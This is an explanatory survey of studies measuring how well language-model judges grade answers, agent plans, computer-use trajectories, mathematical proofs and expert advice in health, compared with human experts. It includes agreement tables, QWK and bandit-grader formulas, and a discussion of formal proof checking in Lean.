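In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether model judges have trouble marking answers to questions they can't answer themselves when they have no reference answer. They worked with experts to write 160 business and finance questions, which took about an hour each, and a reference answer to each. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after finding that 15 of the 40 reference answers, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or inconsistent. One of them gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

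Six models gave 1,200 responses to the questions. Three analysts with finance degrees labelled each response, and the researchers dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect response with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with the human-written answer as the reference. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and the analysts, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

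| Judge | Judge's own answer was | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
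| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with the analysts much less on the questions it had got wrong. Those questions were probably harder, so the drop alone doesn't prove that not knowing the answer caused it. The results with a human reference are better evidence, because giving judges the reference restored most or all of the lost agreement on the same questions. A judge's own answer helped when it was right but usually hurt when it was wrong. An overall score can hide this problem if the judge knows most of the answers.

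A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge. When the judges graded one response at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference reached a kappa of 0.54 on the questions it could answer and 0.56 on the others. GPT-4o with its own reference reached 0.52 and 0.13, respectively.

Correctness mattered more than who wrote the reference. GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as the human ones once people had confirmed they were right. A reference with a plausible mistake led judges to reject correct responses, and could be worse than no reference or even than a reference for an unrelated question. Judges occasionally identified the mistake and overruled the reference. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can check model-written references instead of writing their own, although a judge that uses its own answers as references favours its own responses more. The analysts saw the human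 references too, so any mistake in them would have influenced the judge's verdicts and the analysts' labels in the same direction.

The main counterargument is that checking can be much easier than solving. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Zhou and colleagues give this "verification asymmetry" as a reason to study judging as a separate skill. The asymmetry helps most when a judge has a quick test that doesn't depend on how someone found the answer. No such test catches the overlooked case in the equation above, because substituting 8 confirms that it is a solution but doesn't reveal that there is another.

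Language models can sometimes grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves. On the questions they had got wrong, GPT-4o and Llama still reached kappas of 0.30 and 0.39 without help, so they could recognise some errors without knowing the answer. A judge may also know how to solve a problem and still grade it badly, as the easy problems in Zhou and colleagues' test show. Whether a judge can answer a question is therefore best treated as a strong but imperfect sign of whether to trust its verdict.

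### Tool calls that become harder to judge

*AgentJudgeBench*, released by the software company ServiceNow in August 2026, varies the difficulty of tasks for AI agents. Each task gives a model a request and 8 to 19 software tools to choose from, and the model has to plan two to five tool calls in the right order. The researchers made the requests harder by wording them more vaguely, without changing the correct calls.

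A program scores each plan from 0 to 1 on its choice of tools, their inputs, their order and how much of the request they cover. A judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on the same four criteria. Agreement is 100% minus the average gap between the two scores. The table shows agreement for each generator, averaged over six judges that range from a 20-billion-parameter open model to GPT-5.4.

| Generator | Easy, with correct calls shown | Hard, with correct calls shown | Easy, not shown | Hard, not shown |
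|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 86.3% | 76.2% | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.9% | 81.4% | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.2% | 82.3% | 93.9% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.8% | 84.6% | 95.2% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5% | 80.1% | 86.0% | 79.5% |

Over all five generators, average agreement fell from 88.9% on easy tasks to 80.9% on hard ones when the judge saw the correct calls, and from 90.5% to 78.6% when it didn't. The reported ceiling of 77 to 82% on hard tasks without the correct calls fits each judge's average over the generators, which ranged from 77.9% to 79.7%. Results for some generators fell outside that range, with all six judges scoring between 83.3% and 84.6% on Llama-3.3-70B's plans and between 69.0% and 73.3% on SmolLM3-3B's.

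The similar scores may be weak evidence of the judges' ability. Prompts that omitted the correct calls included an instruction to give full marks by default. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an agreement rate equal to the generator's average score from the program. Judges that mostly follow the default will therefore have similar agreement rates, and will do worst on the weakest generator, whose plans contain the most errors. This could explain why the open models' results seem to contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that weak generators' errors are easier to catch.

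With a prompt that set a default of 0.5, agreement on hard tasks rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B and 4.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, but by no more than one point for the three other generators. The researchers take this as evidence that task difficulty limits capable generators. Some of that difficulty may come from the scoring program, because a vague request can allow several reasonable plans and the program accepts only the original one. In a check of 120 hard tasks, a human annotator agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores. Of the 21 disagreements about tool choice, 9 involved an equivalent tool or a defensible extra call.

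Seeing the correct calls lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 as a judge and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas the references in Krumdick and colleagues' test helped. The researchers attribute the drop to these judges following the reference too closely and penalising plans that would have worked in a different order. But when they swapped in the correct calls from an unrelated task, Gemini's agreement on medium and hard tasks stayed the same. A judge that followed an unrelated reference closely would have marked nearly everything wrong, so their explanation seems incomplete.

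### Judging computer use from screenshots

A judge can do better when it sees the results of an agent's actions. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), released in September by NVIDIA, tested judges on 305 tasks in which an agent operates a Linux computer, often over many steps and several applications. The tasks contain 2,814 subgoals, such as opening a file or changing a setting, which the agent must complete in order. For every step, the judge decides which subgoal the agent is working on, whether that subgoal is feasible, and whether the step makes progress on it or completes it. Annotators made the same decisions, spending 5 to 20 hours on each task.

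The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning effort, with independent human reviewers. The first four rows use macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives "yes" and "no" labels equal weight even if one is rare. The last row shows the share of subgoals whose final status the judge got right.

| Decision | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal a step is for | 97.0 | 98.4 |
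| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Final status of each subgoal | 94.1% | 95.6% |

Sol came within 1.5 points of the reviewers on the final status of subgoals, for under a dollar per task. The 94.3 for completed steps is somewhat inflated, because the researchers scored this decision only where the judge had already been right about progress. These figures also aren't comparable with the agreement rates in *AgentJudgeBench*, which use a different measure and come mostly from older judges. The judges also had different evidence in the two tasks. A screenshot may show that a file has been saved, whereas the judges of tool calls had only a plan that no one had run.

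Feasibility is harder to judge from a screenshot. To decide that a subgoal is impossible, a judge has to rule out every menu or command that might achieve it, which is close to solving the task itself. Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are also more subjective, but the human reviewers still scored above 90 on both. More reasoning raised Sol's score on completed steps from 67.8 with no reasoning to 94.3 at the highest effort, but lowered its feasibility score from 67.5 to 61.9. Sol labeled subgoals infeasible 9.7% of the time with no reasoning and 5.1% at the highest effort, compared with 15.3% for the human annotators.

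## Grading mathematical proofs

A proof problem gives the conclusion in advance, so a wrong proof usually ends with the same line as a right one. The judge therefore has to follow the argument and decide whether each step is justified, whereas for many of the questions in JudgeBench it could solve the problem itself and compare final answers. One false step can invalidate everything that depends on it, even if the rest of a long argument is sound. The judge also has to tell a real gap from a step that the writer left out because any mathematician could fill it in.

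Even when a problem has a short answer, checking only that answer can miss many flawed solutions. For *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) commissioned 200 olympiad-level inequality problems with answers that a program can check, such as the largest constant for which an inequality holds. They also used model judges to check the solutions for four kinds of flaw: generalising from a few examples, skipping a logical step, approximating without justification and miscalculating. When a solution needed both a correct answer and none of these flaws, accuracy fell by up to 65.5 percentage points, and OpenAI's o1 scored only 8%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the judge that checked for miscalculations was right on only 71% of human-labelled solutions.

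*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used human graders and found a smaller but still large gap. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer cut o3's score by almost 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 8%. Only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong proofs included an admission that the proof had failed, and o3 wrote 109 of them.

### Pass or fail on competition proofs

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, mostly at high-school level. Thirteen graders, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in their countries' selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect, and judged 43% correct. Dekoninck's team then tested model judges on 292 of the proofs, 36% of them correct. The table shows how often each judge matched the human label with one attempt, with a majority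 vote of five attempts, and with one attempt and the official solution in the prompt.

| Judge | One attempt | Majority of five | One attempt with solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% | 85.2% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | 84.6% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% | – |

GPT-4.1 scored below the 64% that a judge would get by rejecting every proof. The human baseline of 90.4% is how often two graders agreed on the roughly one-tenth of the whole corpus that both had marked. With only 292 test proofs, the sampling error is about 3.5 points either way, which is too large to distinguish GPT-5's performance from that of the human graders.

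Agreement between two graders can understate how often each is right, as in the earlier example of two experts. If each grader errs independently with probability p, then:

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

This gives p of about 5%, and GPT-5's 89.3% would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 94%. But the assumption of independence is doubtful. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and two graders, or a grader and a model, can both miss an error that is hard to spot.

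For many of the proofs, the graders saw a list of potential problems written by o4-mini, which could have biased their labels towards o4-mini's own verdicts. Dekoninck and colleagues checked for this and found no significant change in agreement after they introduced the lists.

Of the four models that judged their own proofs, all but Qwen3-235B were less accurate on them than on other models' proofs. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 83.1% of the whole test set. A model that accepts a false step when writing a proof may well accept it again when judging the proof, which makes self-checking less useful.

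Judges were more useful for choosing among several attempts. For each hard problem, o4-mini wrote eight proofs and then picked one. A proof picked at random was correct 26% of the time. Scoring the proofs separately raised this to 36%, and comparing them in pairs, as in a tournament, raised it to 47%. The tournament doesn't require the judge to decide whether any proof is fully correct, but it can't help when all eight are wrong.

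Reinforcement learning on human verdicts for other proofs in the corpus also helped, raising an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 70.7% to 83.8%. The training proofs resembled the test proofs, and the gain was smaller on proofs from outside the corpus.

### Cheap judges with a reference solution

A judge needs less mathematical ability if it can compare a proof with a correct one. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested whether inexpensive open models can grade proofs well enough when they have a reference solution. The test used IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 candidate proofs for 30 olympiad problems, with an expert's grade from 0 to 7 for each proof. The judges saw the problem, the reference solution and the candidate proof, and could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. A grade of 6 or more counted as a pass.

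Grayzel compared cheap and frontier judges on a random sample of 200 proofs. Most of the proofs fail, so the table reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

| Judge | Pass/fail agreement | Cohen's kappa | Cost for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Majority of three cheap judges | 85.5% | 0.67 | $1.73 |
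| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default effort | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | 0.00 | $0.00 |

According to the statistical test, three of the cheap judges (GPT-OSS, DeepSeek and the majority vote) could not plausibly be more than five points worse than a frontier judge. Gemma was measurably worse. The test doesn't show that GPT-OSS is better than Opus, and GPT-OSS's average over four runs was 85.1%, slightly below Opus's single run.

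Only the cheap judges graded all 1,000 proofs. On that set, DeepSeek scored 87.3% and GPT-OSS scored 84.2%. A unanimous rule, which passed a proof only when all three judges passed it, scored 87.9%, and experts had also passed 85.5% of the proofs it accepted. A majority vote accepted 91% of the good proofs, compared with 78% for the unanimous rule, but only 74% of its approvals were right. Someone who plans to rely on an approved proof would probably prefer the unanimous rule.

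Approvals under the unanimous rule were also more trustworthy on ProofBench, a separate set of 435 proofs written by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But the ranking of the three judges reversed, with Gemma moving from last to first, so Grayzel doesn't recommend one model as the best cheap judge.

Some disagreements with the experts come from the grading scale. The unanimous rule wrongly passed 45 of the 1,000 proofs, and 32 of those had an expert grade of 4 or 5. A judge that assessed such a proof as mostly right had to grade it either 1 or 6. GPT-5.5 re-graded 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, and agreed with the human on 22 and with the cheap judges on 18. Many of these cases depended on a convention, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

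### University proofs and lenient judges

Judges did noticeably worse on university mathematics. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contains 272 upper-undergraduate and early-graduate problems in ten fields, including analysis and graph theory. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more was a pass. Two experts graded each problem whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements.

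The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows how three of the seven judges compared with them.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Share of failed proofs that the judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed almost 40% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed. The researchers considered GPT-5.2 Pro the strongest judge. Its two rates in the table imply that it agreed with the experts on about 82% of proofs. The experts had failed about one in six of the proofs it passed.

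The judges were too generous in some fields and too harsh in others. In combinatorics, Llama's average grade was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 graded about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept unstated steps in a standard contour integral, while the models penalise them. The quality of the proofs probably matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a passing grade on only 27.3% of the combinatorics problems, so lenient judges had many wrong proofs to overrate. In a field where nearly every proof is right, almost any grading error would be a grade that is too low.

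The researchers also compared two rubrics. The expert rubric allowed steps that a specialist would find trivial, while the course rubric penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's grades correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's own standard of rigour largely overrides the instructions. But the human experts used only the expert rubric, so there are no human grades to show how much the course rubric should have changed the model's. Still, the result suggests that a more detailed rubric won't fix the leniency by itself.

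Some researchers still use people to grade advanced proofs. In *GTBench* (2026), three experienced graders marked all the answers to its 11 graduate-level proof problems in graph theory, because the researchers considered a model judge alone too unreliable.

### Partial credit and quadratic weighted kappa

Olympiad graders usually give each proof 0 to 7 points, and a judge that gives 6 instead of 7 has made a much smaller mistake than one that gives 7 instead of 0. Ordinary Cohen's kappa treats both simply as disagreements. Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

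$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of proofs that got grade $i$ from one grader and $j$ from the other. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance if each grader kept their usual mix of grades, and $N$ is the number of possible grades, which is 8 on a scale from 0 to 7. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

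Suppose two judges grade the same four proofs.

| Proof | Human grade | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Judge A is off by one every time, so its average squared error is 1. Judge B matches the human on three proofs and misses the other by 7, so its average squared error is 49/4, or 12.25. Pairing every human grade with every grade from a given judge gives the average squared error expected by chance, which is 18.5 for both judges. The constant $(N-1)^2$ cancels out, so Judge A's QWK is 1 − 1/18.5, or 0.95, and Judge B's is 1 − 12.25/18.5, or 0.34. Although Judge A never gives the exact grade, it is clearly better at distinguishing good proofs from bad ones.

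The same effect appears in real data. On a five-level score in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, the judge matched the experts' level exactly only 66.7% of the time but had a QWK of 0.84, within the experts' own range of 0.74 to 0.90. Unlike an ordinary correlation, QWK also penalises a judge that ranks proofs sensibly but grades them all too high. QWK is zero for a judge that gives every proof a 7.

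### Errors planted in correct proofs

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used QWK to test whether judges can give the right partial credit. They started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and planted errors for which a solution should lose particular points under the official marking scheme. The test, Trojan-Bench(H), has 48 solutions. The most common errors are logical gaps and misapplied theorems, and a few are small calculation mistakes.

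Two human annotators graded all the solutions independently. They gave the same grade 58% of the time, came within one point of each other 85% of the time, and had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final grade for each solution.

None of the 20 models reached the humans' 0.76. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closest, at 0.69, when it had a reference solution and the marking scheme and the researchers averaged its grades over 16 attempts. Without those aids, the best result was 0.53. The humans' lead may well be larger than 0.07, because the models had to match the agreed grades, whereas each annotator had to match another person's first attempt. But 48 solutions are too few to measure a difference of 0.07 precisely.

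Most judges graded too generously when given the marking scheme. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average, and GPT-4o gave about 3 too many. Having a judge grade each solution 16 times didn't remove this error, because it usually made the same mistake each time. Gemini gave the same grade every time on 38 of the 48 solutions.

The marking scheme lowered the QWK of some judges. Kimi-K2.5 averaged 0.37 without the reference solution and marking scheme and 0.28 with them. On one solution that deserved 0, it listed six major faults and gave an average of 0.69 points when it saw only the problem and the solution. With the marking scheme, it gave 7 points in all 16 attempts. Ospanov's team argue that weaker judges go through the scheme line by line and award points when the expected theorem or construction appears, even if the argument uses it wrongly. A planted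 error may be especially likely to mislead such a judge, since most of the text around it still resembles the official solution.

### Why human-level results and large gaps can both be right

Dekoninck's team describe language models as human-level judges, while Ospanov's team conclude that the best models "still leave considerable room for improvement". The teams set different tasks, and the other two studies used different tasks again.

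| Study | Verdict | Extra material for the judge | Errors | Failed proofs that judges passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Pass or fail | None | Natural | At most 17% (GPT-5) |
| Grayzel | Four grades, scored as pass or fail | Reference solution | Natural | 7% (unanimous rule) to 28% (Gemma) |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | Grade from 0 to 1, also scored as pass or fail | Rubric | Natural | 38% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
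| Ospanov and colleagues | Grade from 0 to 7 | Reference and marking scheme, or none | Planted | – |

The last column uses the published rates and counts. GPT-5's figure is an upper limit that assumes all its mistakes were wrong approvals.

Pass/fail scoring hides many errors in partial credit. If a proof deserves 1 point and the judge gives it 5, both scores count as a fail, so the judge is counted as correct, but the same mistake adds 16 to the squared error in QWK. Dekoninck's team suggests that grading on a scale is harder than pass/fail grading, and gives this as one reason its results were better than those in earlier work on proof grading.

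The type of verdict doesn't fully explain the difference, since GPT-5.2 Pro was much too lenient on QEDBench even when the researchers counted only passes and fails. University mathematics may be harder to check, and some of the QEDBench proofs came from newer models, whose errors tend to be less obvious. The two teams may also have disagreed about which omissions are harmless and which are real gaps.

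Reference solutions had little effect on pass/fail grading in the Open Proof Corpus, where GPT-5's accuracy changed by 0.3 points. In the test with planted errors, the reference and marking scheme together raised QWK by 0.06 on average. A plausible reason for the difference is that an able judge can find a gap without help but can't work out how many points the organisers deduct for it. Cheaper judges may gain more from a reference. Grayzel cites a study in which cheaper judges were about 10% less accurate than frontier judges when neither had a reference, but the best cheaper judges matched the frontier judges when all had one.

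Planted errors seem to be harder to grade than natural ones. With a reference and marking scheme, Qwen3.5-27B had a QWK of 0.80 on ProofBench, where models had made the errors themselves, but only 0.36 on Trojan-Bench(H), where the errors were planted. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting errors, because the problems and graders also differed, and QWK tends to be higher when a set contains many very good and very bad proofs. It does show that a judge can do well on one collection of proofs and badly on another.

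The human baselines also aren't directly comparable. The 90.4% from the Open Proof Corpus is agreement on pass or fail, measured on a different sample of proofs from the one the models judged, while the 0.76 from Ospanov's team is agreement on an eight-point scale, measured on the same 48 solutions. It is reasonable to consider GPT-5 close to human level at accepting or rejecting typical competition proofs from 2025, but this conclusion doesn't extend to awarding partial credit or checking university proofs.

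### Testing every possible grade

The judges' grades were still too high when the same question was repeated, so Ospanov and colleagues built a grader that generates arguments for each of the eight grades, from 0 to 7. They call it MABGrader, after the "multi-armed bandit", a standard problem in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines in a limited number of plays. In MABGrader, the grades take the place of the machines.

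The model first writes a justification for every grade, as if that grade were correct. It then acts as a judge of these justifications and rates how fair one of them is, from 1 to 5. The program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. After rating each justification once, it chooses which grade to test next with this formula:

$$g_t = \arg\max_{g \in \{0,\dots,7\}} \left[\hat{\mu}_g(t) + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g(t)}}\right]$$

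The first term, $\hat{\mu}_g(t)$, is the average rating of grade g so far. The second is a bonus for grades with few ratings, where $N_g(t)$ is the number of ratings before round t and c sets the size of the bonus. The main experiments used c = 0.25 and 16 ratings for each solution.

For example, suppose that by round 10, grade 5 has two ratings that average 0.875, grade 3 has one rating of 0.75, and the other grades have done worse. Grade 5 scores 0.875 + 0.379 = 1.25 and grade 3 scores 0.75 + 0.536 = 1.29, so the program tests grade 3 again. A second rating of 1 would bring grade 3 level with grade 5. If the rating were any lower, the program would test grade 5 next.

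The table compares MABGrader with a majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts, using the prompt from an earlier system, ProofGrader. All the judges had the reference solution and marking scheme.

| Model | QWK, majority vote | QWK, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The reported 26.4% gain from MABGrader matches the average of the four relative improvements. The strongest model didn't improve at all, so MABGrader mainly helped weaker judges catch up. It also cut Gemini's average overgrading from about 1.4 points to 0.3.

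A solution to a cupcake-sharing problem shows how the method can help. The solution defines a graph that links people to single cupcakes instead of groups of cupcakes, then applies a theorem about matchings to this wrong graph. In ordinary grading, Gemini deducted points for the definition but gave full credit for the later steps. Its majority grade was 6. When it had to defend a grade of 0, it identified the theorem as meaningless for the wrong graph. MABGrader chose 0, the same grade the annotators gave.

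Most of the benefit seems to come from writing and rating a justification for every grade, and little from the bandit formula. Rating all eight justifications five times each gave Qwen3.5-27B a QWK of 0.56, almost the same as the 0.57 it reached with the formula, though the formula needed only 16 ratings instead of 40. Some of the gain may also come from how the program settles ties. In one example, the model gave full marks to the justifications for both 5 and 7, and the program returned 5 because it was the lower grade. This rule will improve the score of almost any judge that is too generous.

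The team also trained judges on 200 solutions in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted errors. To test a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on unfamiliar problems, they left the 2025 USAMO out of its training data. The model's QWK on those problems rose from 0.02 to 0.23, still far below the annotators' score.

### Formal proof checkers

Formal proof checkers remove the need to judge whether each step follows. In a system such as Lean, a person or a model writes the theorem and the proof in a programming language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. It rejects a proof with a gap, however convincing the text looks, and returns the same result every time.

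Proofs in that form are hard for models to write. In the 2025 comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues, the best formal model, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved less than 19% of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of the problems they tested from the same set. Seed-Prover reached 50% in Lean the same year, so the earlier gap doesn't reliably show what current systems can do.

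Someone still has to check that the formal theorem has the intended meaning. A problem from the 2026 test by Ospanov and colleagues illustrates this. It gives two positive integers k and d, and asks for a proof that, for every large enough odd number n, all the digits of $n^k$ in base 2n are greater than d. A natural way to formalise the claim about the digits is:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n^k}{(2n)^i} \right\rfloor \bmod 2n > d \quad \text{for } i = 0, 1, \dots, k-1$$

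This covers the last k digits of $n^k$, so it matches the original problem only if $n^k has no other digits, which is true because $n^k < (2n)^k$. The official marking scheme gives a point for proving this, and a sample solution in the paper loses that point by leaving it out. Lean could accept a complete proof of the formula above without this step, because the formal statement covers only those k digits. If the formaliser instead let i be any whole number, the statement would be false, since the leading zeros aren't greater than d.

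A wrong statement can also be too easy to prove. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a theorem about natural numbers a and b assumes that a − b < 0, the assumption can never hold, so any conclusion follows from it. Lean will accept the proof, which is valid but doesn't solve the intended problem.

Formal checking also doesn't automatically grade a proof written in ordinary language. Someone has to translate the proof into a formal language such as Lean first, and a capable translator may fill in a missing step without mentioning it. Lean would then confirm that the theorem is true, but a grader would still have to compare the translation with the original to decide whether the student had proved it.

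## Answers in health, law and teaching compared with practitioners' judgments

No program can check a court ruling or medical advice the way Lean checks a proof, so researchers compare the model's verdicts with those of practitioners. Agreement varies widely. One model gave 85 points to a legal ruling that the official examiners marked at 8, while another agreed with language teachers on nine out of ten verdicts.

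### Dietitians and psychologists in 2024

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten registered dietitians, with about 10 years of experience on average, and ten clinical psychologists, with about 15. The researchers wrote 25 requests for advice in each field, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered all of them. For each pair of answers, the experts chose the better one overall, answered two narrower questions (such as which answer was more accurate) and gave their reasons. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, and in one condition it was prompted to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist.

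The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the experts, with the ordinary prompt and with the expert persona.

| Question | Dietetics, ordinary | Dietetics, persona | Mental health, ordinary | Mental health, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
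| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalization | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

On the overall choice, dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and psychologists 72%. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Even with the persona, GPT-4's agreement with the experts was only about two-thirds as far above chance as the experts' agreement with each other.

Each field had 50 narrow questions across five categories, so one changed verdict can move a category's percentage by about ten points. The overall percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each of the 25 requests counted once. If so, the persona changed the result on only one request in each field, and the sampling error is almost 20 points either way. Both fields show a shortfall against the experts, but the test is too small to establish its size.

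The experts put accuracy and safety first when explaining their judgments. One dietitian objected to an answer that failed to warn a person with diabetes about the ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer "harmful, bad" because it told the reader which condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked problems like these, and its explanations mostly repeated details from the request or the answers.

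GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts preferred short answers in simple language. One psychologist preferred a brief answer because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might find extra information worrying. The persona may have widened this difference by pushing GPT-4 towards technical language. That would fit the fall from 70% to 40%, though the fall amounts to only about three questions.

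GPT-4 explained each choice only after making it, so its explanations may not show why it made that choice. It also had no chance to reason beforehand, unlike most of the better judges in the tests of hard reasoning.

Szymanski and colleagues then asked ten lay people per field to choose between the same answers. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. The researchers suspect this is because developers train models mostly on non-experts' preferences, but the experiment didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that lay people and GPT-4 both miss errors a professional would catch, and so rely on similar cues, such as the amount of detail.

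### Physicians' criteria and the HealthBench grader

One response to this problem is to ask experts for their standards in advance. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians write criteria for a good reply and a model grader decides whether an answer meets each one.

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. A physician might write these criteria:

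| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care immediately | +10 |
| Explains that fever is more dangerous at this age | +5 |
| Asks about feeding and drowsiness | +3 |
| Suggests giving aspirin | −10 |

A common way to turn the verdicts into a score is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total points of the criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive points}}$$

An answer that meets the first two criteria scores 15/18, or 83%. If it also suggests aspirin, it scores 5/18, or 28%. The physician has already made the hardest decisions, that urgent care matters most and that aspirin is a serious mistake. The judge only has to check whether the answer includes these recommendations, which it can do without knowing why they matter.

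The method has two weaknesses. A dangerous suggestion doesn't lower an answer's score if the physician didn't anticipate it, and some criteria still require professional judgment, such as whether the advice suits the patient's circumstances.

HealthBench also includes physicians' verdicts on whether answers meet 34 shared criteria, so researchers can test other graders against them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested five judges this way: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They compared the panel's verdicts with the physicians' majority verdict on 799 items, leaving out ties, and measured agreement by macro-F1, on which a coin toss would score about 0.5.

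The panel scored 0.619 with HealthBench's official grader prompt and about 0.68 when the benchmark's annotation guideline replaced it. The best version, a guideline reworded by Claude Opus 5.5, reached 0.689. Even when given physicians' criteria, these 2026 models fell well short of reproducing physicians' verdicts.

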